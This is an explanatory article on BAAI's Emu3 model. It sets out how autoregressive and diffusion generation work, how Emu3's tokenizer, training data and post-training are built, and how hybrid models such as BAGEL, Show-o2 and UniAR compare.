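# Emu3 and the Choice Between Autoregression and Diffusion for Multimodal AI

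## How autoregressive and diffusion models generate text, images and video

Generative models are neural networks that learn from large collections of text, images or video and produce new material of the same kind. Most use one of two methods, autoregression or diffusion. An autoregressive model produces its output as a sequence, one item at a time, and predicts each item from all the items before it. Almost every large language model works this way. Most image and video generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over several steps, working on the whole output at once.

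Emu3 uses autoregression alone for text, images and video. Its developer, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is a non-profit research laboratory that opened in November 2018 and whose founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. BAAI often releases its models and code openly, and it presents Emu3 as support for using autoregression as the single method for generative AI. Much of the dispute over that claim concerns how autoregression and diffusion work, particularly how each method must process an image before a model can learn from it.

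### Tokens and next-token prediction

A token is one item from a fixed list of symbols. In text, it can be a word, part of a word or a single character (Chen, Wang and colleagues' 2024 survey, *Next Token Prediction Towards Multimodal Intelligence*).

The network that makes the predictions is nearly always a transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where an operation called attention lets each position use information from the others. For next-token prediction, a mask blocks information from later positions, so a single pass over a training text produces a prediction at every position.

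The mathematics starts from the chain rule of probability. For a sequence x of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on,

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This rule is exact and holds for any data in any order. It does not depend on the data being language, which is a large part of autoregression's appeal as a universal method.

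Training adjusts the network so that the real next token gets a high probability. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

L = −∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is called the cross-entropy loss. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this objective maximizes the exact probability of the data, whereas diffusion training uses an approximation to it.

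An autoregressive model generates output by sampling one token from its predicted probabilities, appending it to the sequence and running again. A thousand tokens therefore require a thousand sequential passes through the network.

### How a vision tokenizer rounds a picture

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, three per pixel, and attention over a sequence that long takes a lot of computation. A vision tokenizer is a network that turns the picture into a much shorter sequence of tokens, and turns tokens back into pixels. The tokenizer in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which describes OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, produces a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. DALL·E puts up to 256 text tokens in front of those 1,024 image tokens, and a transformer models them all as one sequence.

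A picture has no natural order, so a model's designers must choose one for the grid. The usual choice is raster-scan order, row by row. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021) describes Image GPT, a forerunner of DALL·E, as using this order.

In the most common design, an encoder network first turns each region of the picture into a vector z of real numbers. The tokenizer then compares z with a codebook, a fixed list of K vectors e₁ to e_K that it has learned in training, and picks the nearest:

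r = argminₖ ‖z − eₖ‖²

The index r is the token. A decoder network later looks up the codebook vector for each token and generates pixels from these vectors. Rounding discards any differences between vectors that map to the same entry, so the decoder can only fill in something plausible. *Phaedra* (2026), a paper on tokenizing physical-science data, plots the encoder's output before and after rounding, and the plots show a continuous spectrum of colours reduced to very few.

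Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, treat quantization as lossy compression. T tokens from a codebook of K entries can carry at most T log₂ K bits. For DALL·E's grid, that is 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes, compared with 197 kilobytes of raw pixel values. To double this limit, a designer can double the number of tokens or square the size of the codebook, here to some 67 million entries. Longer sequences take more computing time, and large codebooks are prone to codebook collapse, where the tokenizer uses only a fraction of the entries. Some designs avoid storing a huge codebook by cutting each vector into parts and rounding the parts separately, but Fang and colleagues show that, for the same number of bits, the best achievable rounding error is never lower than when whole vectors are rounded.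 They also show that using every codebook entry does not guarantee a small error.

*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured the practical effect of this by converting images to tokens and back to pixels, with no generation in between. A text-recognition program then tried to read words that it had read correctly in the originals. When the images were only resized to 256 by 256 pixels, it still read 93% of the words. At the same size, it read 3% with the tokenizer of Chameleon, an early all-autoregressive model from Meta, and 45% with UniTok, which uses several codebooks. Tokenizers that skip the rounding and output continuous tokens (vectors of real numbers) scored from 16% to 76%. These scores overlap with those of the tokenizers that round, so rounding cannot be the only reason words became unreadable.

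These tokenizers also differ in architecture and training data, so the Cosmos family of video tokenizers, whose discrete and continuous versions share one design, is more informative. At the same resolution and the same moderate compression, the program read 45% of words from the continuous version and 30% from the discrete one, compared with 88% after resizing alone. Compression therefore did more damage than rounding. With stronger compression, though, the program read 19% of words from the continuous version and only 1% from the discrete one.

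Wu and colleagues also retrained one discrete tokenizer to test two ways of making text more legible. Adding 230,000 text-rich images to its training data raised legibility by about one percentage point. Reducing its downsampling from 16 times to 8 times in each direction raised legibility from 3% to 26%, but also quadrupled the number of tokens, which an autoregressive model has to generate one at a time.

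### Diffusion and flow matching

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave diffusion the form that later work built on. Training takes an image x₀, picks a random step t between 1 and 1,000, draws random noise ε of the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where well under 1% of the original signal's amplitude remains. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the average squared error of that prediction, which is a far simpler task than it may sound:

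L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Generation runs the other way. The loop begins with pure noise and, for t = 1,000 down to 1, computes

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ · ε̂(xₜ, t) / √(1 − aₜ)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

Here βₜ is step t's small share of the noise, and z is fresh random noise, scaled by σₜ and left out of the last step. Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds some fresh noise, and on balance the image gets cleaner. Every step updates all the pixels at once, in no particular order.

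Many newer image generators use flow matching, a close variant of diffusion. It mixes an image with noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction from one to the other. The model then generates an image by following the predicted direction in small steps.

In the 2020 experiments, the diffusion model reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, which was better than most published models at the time. (FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.) But it did clearly worse on the measure that autoregression optimizes, needing up to 3.75 bits to encode each colour value where an autoregressive transformer needed 2.80. Ho and colleagues traced this to detail too fine to see, which took up more than half of the diffusion model's bits. When they trained on the proper likelihood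 bound instead of the simplified loss above, the bits per colour value fell slightly, to 3.70, but the FID worsened to 13.51. Exact likelihood may therefore matter less for pictures than for text, where the reader sees every token.

Running diffusion directly on pixels is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) compressed each image with an encoder and ran diffusion on the compressed version. They used attention layers to bring in the text prompt. The loss is the same, but computed on the compressed image. After two million training steps, a model working on images shrunk eightfold in each direction beat the pixel version by 38 FID points. Shrinking them 32-fold lost too much information. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator, grew out of this work.

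Some of these latent diffusion models rounded their latents to codebook entries, while others kept them continuous. The rounded versions reconstructed images slightly less well but sometimes generated better ones. A tokenizer that preserves less detail can evidently make generation easier, so reconstruction scores like TokBench's indicate the upper limit on the quality of generated images but don't predict the quality a model will reach.

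Both methods extend to video. A diffusion model adds noise to all frames of a clip and removes it from all of them together. An autoregressive model needs a tokenizer that compresses time as well as space. If the tokenizer reduces time fourfold and height and width eightfold each, one second of film (24 frames) at 256 by 256 pixels becomes 6 × 32 × 32 = 6,144 tokens.

### Masked discrete diffusion

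Diffusion can also work on tokens, by hiding them instead of adding noise to them. This is called masked discrete diffusion. During training, a random share of the tokens in a sequence is hidden, and a transformer predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. The loss is again cross-entropy, computed only at the hidden positions. To generate, the model starts with every token hidden, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions it rates most probable, and repeats the process on the rest.

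A picture of 1,024 tokens may then take a few dozen rounds instead of 1,024 passes. But the model chooses the tokens within each round independently of one another, so they can clash, and clashes become more common with fewer rounds.

*Cheers* (2026) lists MMaDA and UniDisc as models that use masking or denoising for both text and images. It says this approach is much faster than token-by-token prediction and can fill gaps in an image and its text jointly. When such a model generates images from a codebook, it loses information to rounding in its vision tokenizer, as an autoregressive model does.

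### Compositional vision-language models

The standard design for answering questions about images, rather than generating them, is the compositional model, which joins a separately trained image encoder to a language model. The encoder is often CLIP, a network trained on a large collection of captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A small connector network converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside its text tokens. Zhao and colleagues note that the connector in MiniGPT-4 is a single trainable layer.

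The language model then answers by ordinary next-token prediction. Because the image is only an input, the model does not have to predict it, so the encoder can pass on continuous vectors instead of rounding them to entries in a codebook. These models do not generate images because they output only text tokens, and CLIP has no decoder to turn its vectors back into a picture.

### Why text and images took different routes

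Text suits autoregression because it consists of discrete symbols in a natural order, and because many tasks, from translation to programming, can be treated as continuing a sequence. Research on scaling also found that next-token prediction keeps improving with more data and computing power.

Image generation could also have settled on autoregression. DALL·E was autoregressive, and so was Parti, which Google released in 2022. Among the text-to-image models compared in *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI-generated art, Parti had the best FID, scoring 7.23 on the MS-COCO image collection without training on it. The guided latent diffusion model of Rombach and colleagues scored 12.63.

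Efficiency and access are the more likely reasons. The latent diffusion model had 1.45 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and came close to an autoregressive competitor with 4 billion, which scored 11.84. Rombach and colleagues argued that autoregressive transformers can be trained only with compression so heavy that it limits their quality, and that putting a two-dimensional picture into an arbitrary one-dimensional order discards its structure. They also published their trained models for others to build on. Hu and colleagues counted 321 papers on diffusion-based video generation accepted by the leading computer-vision conferences by 2025, and 37 on autoregressive video generation. Paper counts measure research effort, and an approach that receives nearly nine times the effort should be ahead for that reason alone.

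As a result, the field split into one family of models for understanding images and another for generating them. Interest in a unified model, which does both, is partly practical, because such a model could follow complicated instructions when it draws or sketch a diagram while it reasons. BAAI is also drawn to the simplicity of a unified model. *Emu3* (2024), the preprint that introduced BAAI's model, argues that reducing everything to tokens makes training and use easier to scale.

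Another hope is that learning to generate images improves a model's understanding of them, and vice versa. Su, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation*, tested whether generation helps understanding by training three unified models to produce depth maps and object outlines of the images they were given. OpenUni's accuracy on a test of spatial relations rose from 66.7% to 73.9%, but extra training on question-answering alone raised it to 72.2%, so the image-generation tasks account for less than two points of the gain. The three models generate images in different ways, one of them with a diffusion network, and all improved at least a little. This favours putting both skills into one model, but gives no reason to prefer one method of generation for everything.

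### Three positions

Developers of unified models have settled into three camps, and recent papers such as *Argus-Unified* (2026) sort the field in much the same way.

- **Autoregression for everything.** Chameleon and Emu3 predict text and image tokens with one loss and one network, and can borrow the tools of language modelling wholesale. In return they accept the rounding of images, an artificial reading order and one pass per token.
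- **Hybrids.** Models such as Transfusion use next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images. Images can stay continuous and text keeps its order, but the developer now has to balance two kinds of training. *Argus-Unified* adds the objection that separate diffusion training makes poor use of what existing vision-language models have already learned about images.
- **Diffusion for everything.** MMaDA and UniDisc gain parallel generation and the freedom to fill in any part of an output from any other. They give up the exact likelihood and left-to-right order that have served text so well.

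Some models don't fit neatly into one category. Show-o predicts text token by token but generates images by filling in masked tokens. Su and colleagues classify it as autoregressive, while *Cheers* calls it a hybrid, which is the better label if filling in masked tokens counts as diffusion. Other systems can use an autoregressive model to generate all the image tokens and then a diffusion decoder, a separate network, to turn them into pixels. The autoregressive model determines what the picture contains, but diffusion still contributes to how it looks.

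## How Emu3 works and what BAAI claims for it

BAAI described Emu3 in a September 2024 preprint and a revised paper in *Nature* in January 2026. The technical details below come from the preprint, *Emu3*, and details of the *Nature* version come from BAAI's statements and press reports.

Emu3 consists of two networks. The first is a vision tokenizer with about 0.3 billion parameters, according to BAAI's *Emu3* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The second is a transformer with 8 billion parameters that predicts the next token, whether it stands for part of a word, a patch of an image or a patch of a video.

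### The bet on discrete tokens

Emu3 follows Emu and Emu2, which also predicted the next item in a mixed sequence of text and images. Those models predicted text as discrete tokens but images as vectors of real numbers, which need a different loss. *Emu3* lists the first Emu among the models that combine autoregression with diffusion. For Emu3, BAAI turned images and video into discrete tokens too, so that one cross-entropy loss could cover them and text.

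This was a gamble in 2024, because diffusion models dominated image generation and Chameleon had not matched the specialised models. In an interview published in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang, who is also a professor at Peking University, said that a university group might spend a year raising the money and that companies seldom invest heavily in a method nobody has validated. BAAI could take the risk, he said, because it had fairly stable funding and teams and could start building once its researchers agreed on the autoregressive approach.

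### The tokenizer

BAAI built the tokenizer from SBER-MoVQGAN, an open-source image tokenizer. To handle video, the team added two layers each to the encoder and decoder, with filters that slide across time as well as height and width. The resulting tokenizer shrinks video fourfold in time, and both images and video eightfold in height and width.

A 512 by 512 image becomes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 tokens. Four video frames of the same size together also become 4,096 tokens. The encoder reduces each patch to a vector of four numbers, and the tokenizer replaces that vector with one of the 32,768 entries in its codebook.

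Since 32,768 is 2¹⁵, each token carries at most 15 bits, and 4,096 tokens carry at most 61,440 bits, or 7.7 kilobytes. The raw pixel values take up 786 kilobytes for the image, about 100 times as much, and 3.1 megabytes for the four frames, about 400 times as much. Neighbouring frames usually look alike, so video can be compressed more, but the decoder has to infer more when there is fast movement.

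BAAI trained the tokenizer on videos and high-resolution images, using the sum of four losses. The first measures the squared difference between original and reconstructed pixels. The second compares a trained vision network's representations of the two images, which is closer to how similar they look to a person. The third comes from another network, trained to distinguish reconstructions from originals, and pushes the decoder towards realistic texture. The fourth keeps the encoder's vectors close to codebook entries, so that rounding changes them less.

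The team then compressed and reconstructed 3,172 stock videos. At 256 by 256 pixels, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, was 21.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. At 720 by 720, it was 24.3 decibels, an error of about 16. Larger frames probably do better because each patch covers a smaller and simpler part of the scene. But the measure of how similar the videos look hardly changed with resolution.

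### Captions, images and video in one sequence

Each training example is formatted like a short document, with the caption first, then a line of plain text giving the resolution and, for video, the frame rate and duration, and then the vision tokens. BAAI added five special tokens to the vocabulary to mark the start of the visual part, the start of the vision tokens, the end of a row, the end of a frame, and the end of the visual part.

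When the caption comes before the image, the model learns to generate an image that fits the text. BAAI put the caption after the image in part of the data, so the same next-token objective also teaches the model to describe images. Emu3 doesn't need the separately trained text encoder that diffusion models usually need to process the prompt, because the prompt is the beginning of the sequence.

Row-by-row order separates patches that touch in the picture. In a 64 by 64 grid with a marker after every row, the patch directly above a given patch is 65 positions back. The same patch in the previous group of video frames is more than 4,000 positions back. The transformer has to learn from the data that these patches are neighbours.

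The longest sequences come from video. BAAI designed Emu3 to generate clips of five seconds at 24 frames per second:

5 × 24 = 120 frames

120 ÷ 4 = 30 groups of frames

30 × 4,096 = 122,880 tokens

The transformer's context, the longest sequence it can process, is 131,072 tokens, enough for exactly 32 such groups. The row and frame markers add about 2,000 tokens, leaving about 6,000 for the caption and everything else. A six-second clip wouldn't fit because it would need 147,456 tokens.

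Emu3 can still make longer videos by continuing from what it has already generated. In the preprint's examples, the model receives two seconds of video and predicts the next two. BAAI found that repeating this could extend a two-second clip by eight seconds. Ten seconds of video at this size take 245,760 tokens, nearly twice the model's context length, so by the end the model can no longer use the opening frames.

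### The transformer and its loss

The transformer closely follows Llama 2, a language model from Meta. It has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The main change is a larger vocabulary of 184,622 entries, made up of the 32,768 image codes, the special tokens and the text vocabulary of Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba. Each new entry needs its own vector, so the image codes add 134 million parameters to the input table, less than 2% of the whole model's parameters.

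While generating, a transformer stores a key vector and a value vector per attention head for every earlier token, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Emu3 inherits a design in which its 32 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, which saves a lot of memory when generating video. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the keys and values take up 131 kilobytes per token, or about 16 gigabytes for a full five-second clip. Without sharing, they would take up 64 gigabytes.

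BAAI made one adjustment to the standard language-model loss:

L = −∑ₜ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The weight wₜ is 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for vision tokens. The team introduced it to keep vision tokens from dominating the training, since a caption has far fewer tokens than the image it describes. The correction is mild. With a 100-token caption and a 4,096-token image, it lowers the image's share of the total weight from 98% to 95%. Much of the model's skill with language must therefore come from the text-only documents in its training data.

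### Two stages of pre-training

BAAI began pre-training from random parameters rather than from an existing language model. The first stage used text and images but no video. Its context of 5,120 tokens was enough for one 512 by 512 image and a caption of several hundred words. The team packed several short examples into one sequence but never split an image between two sequences.

The second stage added video and lengthened the context to 131,072 tokens. Leaving the long sequences until last saves a great deal of computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. A clip 30 times as long as an image takes about 900 times as much. Even so, BAAI had to split single sequences across several processors.

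The preprint does not give the number of training tokens or the amount of computing power used, so readers cannot compare the cost of training Emu3 with that of a diffusion model of similar quality.

### Training data and the models that captioned it

Emu3's training text came from the Chinese and English collection BAAI had assembled for Aquila, its family of language models. The images came from the open web, BAAI's own collections and AI image generators. BAAI does not name the generators, but most of those available in 2024 used diffusion, so Emu3 was probably trained partly on images made by diffusion models.

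BAAI discarded images smaller than 512 by 512 pixels and scored the rest with a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. It kept images that scored at least 5.5, along with some lower-scoring ones that contained little text and more than one colour. This kind of filter favours attractive photographs over documents, so the team added millions of charts, tables and other text-rich images for question-answering.

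For video, software cut the footage into single scenes and removed clips with too much on-screen text. It also measured the motion between frames and removed clips with almost no motion or very fast motion. Finally, it scored three frames of each clip for attractiveness and discarded the clip if the lowest score was under 5.

Most pictures on the web have poor captions or none, so BAAI had other models write them. OpenAI's GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, described about a million images in detail. BAAI then trained Emu2 on those descriptions and used it to caption the whole collection. For video, GPT-4V received eight frames from each clip and described the content and motion, and people corrected some of the results. The team used these video descriptions to turn its image captioner into a video captioner. It captioned short clips from 12 frames each and split longer ones into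 pieces of 10 to 20 seconds.

Much of what Emu3 learned about how words relate to pictures thus came from other models. Emu2 works with continuous image vectors, the design BAAI meant Emu3 to replace. OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's design, so outsiders can't say which approach it uses. Emu3 contains no part of either model and runs without them, but BAAI could not have produced the same training data without models of other kinds. Training on long synthetic captions also made Emu3 follow long, detailed prompts better than short ones.

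### Separate post-training for generation and understanding

After pre-training, BAAI trained two copies of the model for different tasks and released the weights of both. Emu3-Gen generates images, and Emu3-Chat answers questions about images.

For generation, the first step was quality fine-tuning. BAAI selected images by the average of three automatic scores that estimate human preference, then continued next-token training on those images, applying the loss only to the vision tokens. It also raised the resolution from 512 to 720 pixels, which nearly doubles the number of tokens in a square image, from 4,096 to 8,100.

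The next step was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers of language models use to bring a model's output closer to what people prefer. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model generated eight to ten results. Three people rated each one for its appearance and for how well it matched the prompt, and BAAI kept the best result, y⁺, and the worst, y⁻. The standard DPO loss for such a pair is

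L = −log σ( β · [ log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this step. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred image more probable and the rejected one less probable, both relative to the frozen copy. BAAI combined this loss with the ordinary next-token loss.

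DPO needs the probability of a complete output, which an autoregressive model can compute exactly, so the method works for images as it does for text, without modification. Decoding an image into pixels and encoding it again can produce slightly different tokens, so BAAI stored the tokens the model originally generated and trained on those.

To adapt the pre-trained model for image understanding, BAAI first trained it on images with text and on text alone, ignoring the loss on vision tokens so that it learned to predict only text. BAAI then trained it on question-and-answer pairs about images. At this stage the model accepts images of up to about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a size that takes 16,384 tokens.

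A user who wants Emu3 at its best for both jobs therefore needs two 8-billion-parameter models, which share an architecture and origin. BAAI later released a single model, Emu3-Stage1, that does both jobs with less polish. According to the release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Next-Token Prediction is All You Need*, it comes from the image stage of pre-training and can caption images and generate them at 512 by 512 pixels.

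### From a prompt to a finished picture or video

To generate an image, the transformer receives the prompt and the line with the resolution, then predicts vision tokens row by row. The sample code in BAAI's *Emu3* repository uses the height and width of the grid to restrict which tokens can come next, so the model cannot end a row too early or switch to text before the image is finished.

Emu3 also borrows a technique from diffusion models, classifier-free guidance, which makes the output follow the prompt more closely. For each token the transformer runs twice, once with the real prompt and once with an empty or negative one, such as a list of faults to avoid. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores:

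score = score without prompt + s × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

BAAI set s to 5 in most of its image tests, so a token that the prompt makes slightly more likely becomes much more likely. This requires a second pass through the transformer for every token, so a 512 by 512 image takes 8,192 passes. Once all the tokens have been generated, the tokenizer's decoder converts them into pixels all at once.

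In BAAI's tests, generated videos went through two more networks. The first reduces flicker, and BAAI built it from the part of Stable Video Diffusion that compresses and reconstructs frames. BAAI trained it by comparing clips that had passed through Emu3's tokenizer with the originals, so it repairs some of the damage the tokenizer does. The second enlarges the video by a factor of four. Neither network uses diffusion or determines what happens in the video, but both affect how it looks, and BAAI measured its video scores on the processed clips.

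### Release and early reception

In September 2024, BAAI released the preprint, the two post-trained models, the tokenizer and the code for running the models, under a licence that permits commercial use. Emu3-Stage1 followed in October, with scripts for fine-tuning it. In the spring of 2025, the pre-training scripts, DPO scripts and evaluation code were still on the project's to-do list. Other researchers could use and adapt Emu3 but could not easily repeat its training from the beginning.

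Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the first outside commentators on Emu3. In *Import AI 386*, Clark (2024) found the quality of the output compelling and saw no "particular magic" in the model. He thought it notable because BAAI had left out the usual architectural tricks, and he expected developers to add other kinds of data, such as audio, radar and 3D models, in the same way. He was commenting on BAAI's paper and examples, and reported no tests of his own.

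BAAI formally launched Emu3 in Beijing on 21 October 2024. Its director, Wang Zhongyuan, called Emu3 the organisation's "largest technological contribution in recent years", the South China Morning Post reported. In the press release that CGTN (2024) quoted, Wang said Emu3 had validated next-token prediction as a powerful approach for multimodal models and entirely removed the need for diffusion and compositional designs. He named robots and self-driving cars among the future uses.

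### The Nature paper

The Nature version, *Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models*, appeared on 28 or 29 January 2026. Peking University's *PKU Publishes 6 Papers in Top Journals within 48 Hours* (2026), a notice dated 31 January, lists it among papers published on those two days. Geopolitechs gives February 2026, but the notice had already listed the paper as published by then.

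Huang said that the published research was finished in 2024 and used the first version of Emu3. By the time the Nature paper appeared, BAAI had already released a successor, which *Emu3.5* (2025) describes. The paper therefore shows what BAAI could do in 2024 but is weak evidence of how good its models were in early 2026.

The published version reportedly adds two things to the preprint, the first of which is robot control. BAAI converted Emu3 into a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. The movements are also represented as discrete tokens, so the training method stays the same. BAAI tested the model on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm must carry out several instructions in a row, and Huang said it did as well as models designed for robotics.

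The second addition is output that mixes text and pictures. In *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙”*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, Jin (2026) describes Emu3 continuing a video from its opening and adding a written description to each part, as in a comic strip. In the preprint's examples, Emu3 produces either text or visual material. A model that alternates between them could write illustrated instructions in which each picture depends on the text before it and each passage of text depends on the pictures before it.

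Chinese coverage treated the publication as a national milestone. Jin called it the first original large-model result led by a Chinese research institution to appear in Nature rather than one of its sister journals. The claim is limited to research institutions because the Chinese company DeepSeek had already had a large-model paper on Nature's cover. Jin also quoted Nature's editors as saying that the work matters for building scalable, unified multimodal systems.

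### BAAI's claim, modest and strong

BAAI makes its claim for Emu3 in two forms. The modest one is that autoregression alone can compete with specialised models and is simpler. Huang said in his interview that a purely autoregressive model, without diffusion or a hybrid design, can reach "flagship-level performance" at both understanding and generation. The preprint mostly makes the modest claim too, calling next-token prediction "a promising path", although its conclusion adds that the method is advantageous as well as viable.

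Wang told the newspaper Science and Technology Daily in October 2024 that Emu3 could let the industry concentrate its infrastructure on one technical route, and that its simple design would make commercial use easier. Companies have already spent heavily on chips, software and expertise for training and running language models. If images, video and robot movements can also be represented as tokens, companies can reuse much of that investment for them.

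In the strong form of the claim, Huang described autoregression as "the only universal path capable of handling all modalities", meaning all kinds of data. He sees it as the core of the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can perform as wide a variety of tasks as a human. In Jin's article he extends the claim beyond text, images and video to brain signals, and says that the Emu3 result confirms that the approach is universal. But in the Geopolitechs interview he also calls the extension to every kind of data a belief that BAAI must keep testing against real data.

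The two forms of the claim need different evidence. One autoregressive model that performs about as well as good specialised models is enough to support the modest claim, even if diffusion remains better at some tasks. To justify Huang's word "universal", the method must also keep working on kinds of data that nobody has yet tried. A hybrid or all-diffusion model that handled the same range of data equally well would refute the "only" part of the claim, however good Emu3 was.

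## How hybrid and all-diffusion models divide the work

Emu3's single method has three drawbacks: thousands of sequential passes per image, an artificial reading order, and the rounding of every patch. Developers of rival unified models use diffusion to avoid one or more of these drawbacks. Their designs differ mainly in how much of the output diffusion generates: the final pixels, the value of each image token, the whole image, or both the image and the text.

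### Two losses in one transformer

*Planning and Rendering in Concert* (2026) credits *Transfusion* (2024) with pioneering the hybrid that trains a single transformer with one loss for text and another for images. Xie, Yang and Shou (2025), in *Show-o2*, write the combined loss as

L = α · L_text + L_image

L_text is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a language model. For L_image, Show-o2 uses flow matching:

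xₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

L_image = E ‖v̂(xₜ, t) − (x − ε)‖²

Here x is the image, ε is the noise, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image), and v̂ is the direction the network predicts. The transformer starts out as a language model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. One set of its output layers scores possible text tokens, and another predicts v̂ for images.

L_text measures the probability of a symbol and L_image measures a distance between vectors, so the developer has to find the weight α by experiment. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.2. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 0.25 for BAGEL, a two-loss model from ByteDance, after finding that a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) made the image loss fall faster, while a lower one was better for the text loss. Emu3 also needs a weight, but it balances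 two amounts of the same quantity.

BAGEL and Show-o2 also change the attention pattern. In a sequence made up of a prompt, an image and a further sentence, each word of the prompt can attend only to the words before it, as in any language model. Each patch of the image can attend to the whole prompt and to every other patch, whether it comes earlier or later. The words of the further sentence can attend to the prompt, the image and the words before them. The sequence still runs from left to right overall, so BAGEL can store the keys and values of finished parts as a language model does.

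During training, BAGEL's sequence can include three copies of each image. The model learns to remove noise from the first. The second is clean and represents the finished image, and later text and images can use it but not the noisy copy. The third comes from SigLIP 2, an image encoder like CLIP, and carries more information about what the picture shows. When Deng and colleagues removed the SigLIP 2 copy, BAGEL's score on edits that require reasoning fell by 16%, while its score on ordinary edits hardly changed.

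This design addresses all three of Emu3's problems to some degree. BAGEL's image compressor, borrowed from the image generator FLUX, reduces a 512 by 512 picture to the same 64 by 64 grid as Emu3's tokenizer, but it keeps 16 unrounded numbers at each position, while Emu3's keeps only four and rounds them. Show-o2's compressor, which comes from the video generator Wan2.1, shrinks video by the same factors as Emu3's tokenizer, also without rounding. Because each denoising step updates the whole image, a larger picture requires more computation per step but not more steps.

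One drawback of using two losses is that the model can no longer compute the exact probability of an image, which BAAI used when it applied DPO to Emu3. A two-loss model may also need more than one set of weights. Deng and colleagues compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One used the same weights for everything, one had separate feed-forward layers for image generation, and one had a complete second set of weights that interacted with the first only through attention. All three needed the same amount of computation. The complete second set gave the lowest losses, most clearly for images. BAGEL therefore has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active at a time. The second set roughly doubles the number of parameters, so extra capacity may explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that text and images compete for the same weights.

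Xie and colleagues were more concerned about losing the transformer's existing language skills. Developers usually preserve these by training on large amounts of good text as well, but such text is expensive to collect. Show-o2's first training stage instead kept the language model unchanged and trained only the new parts. For the smaller model, the main run of this stage took about a day and a half on 64 H100 processors. The team then fine-tuned the full model on a much smaller, high-quality collection.

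### A diffusion decoder for tokens chosen by autoregression

A developer can also leave the language model as it is and attach a separate diffusion network. Usually, the language model condenses what the image should show into a few vectors, and the diffusion network generates the image from them. Deng and colleagues rejected this design for BAGEL because the diffusion network cannot recover anything the vectors leave out, which matters most after a long conversation.

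UniAR, from Fudan University and Alibaba, has a much wider connection. Its autoregressive model chooses a full grid of discrete image tokens before diffusion begins. Peng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context*, built the tokenizer from SigLIP 2 and did away with the stored codebook. The tokenizer reduces each region of the picture to 64 bits, which allows 2⁶⁴ different codes without a list of them. It does this at four depths of the encoder, because the shallow layers retain texture and the deep ones retain meaning, and it groups neighbouring regions two by two. At each step, the transformer therefore predicts

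4 depths × 4 regions × 64 bits = 1,024 bits

UniAR generates a 512 by 512 image in 256 steps, using up to 262,144 bits. Emu3 takes 4,096 steps and at most 61,440 bits for an image of the same size. UniAR can therefore pass on about four times as much information in a sixteenth of the steps. But it has to choose all 1,024 bits of a step simultaneously, so none of them can depend on the others.

The diffusion decoder has 2.5 billion parameters and comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It turns the tokens into pixels and can double the resolution to 1,024 by 1,024. It never receives the prompt, so only the autoregressive model is responsible for following instructions. X-Omni, an earlier model with a similar design, gives its decoder the prompt, so it is unclear how much of its success at following instructions comes from diffusion.

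Peng and colleagues measured 13.0 seconds for UniAR's autoregressive stage on a 1,024-pixel image, compared with 101.9 seconds for Janus-Pro and 119.7 for X-Omni on the same processor. Leaving the visual decoders out of these times favours UniAR over Janus-Pro, which is autoregressive throughout and has no diffusion network to run afterwards.

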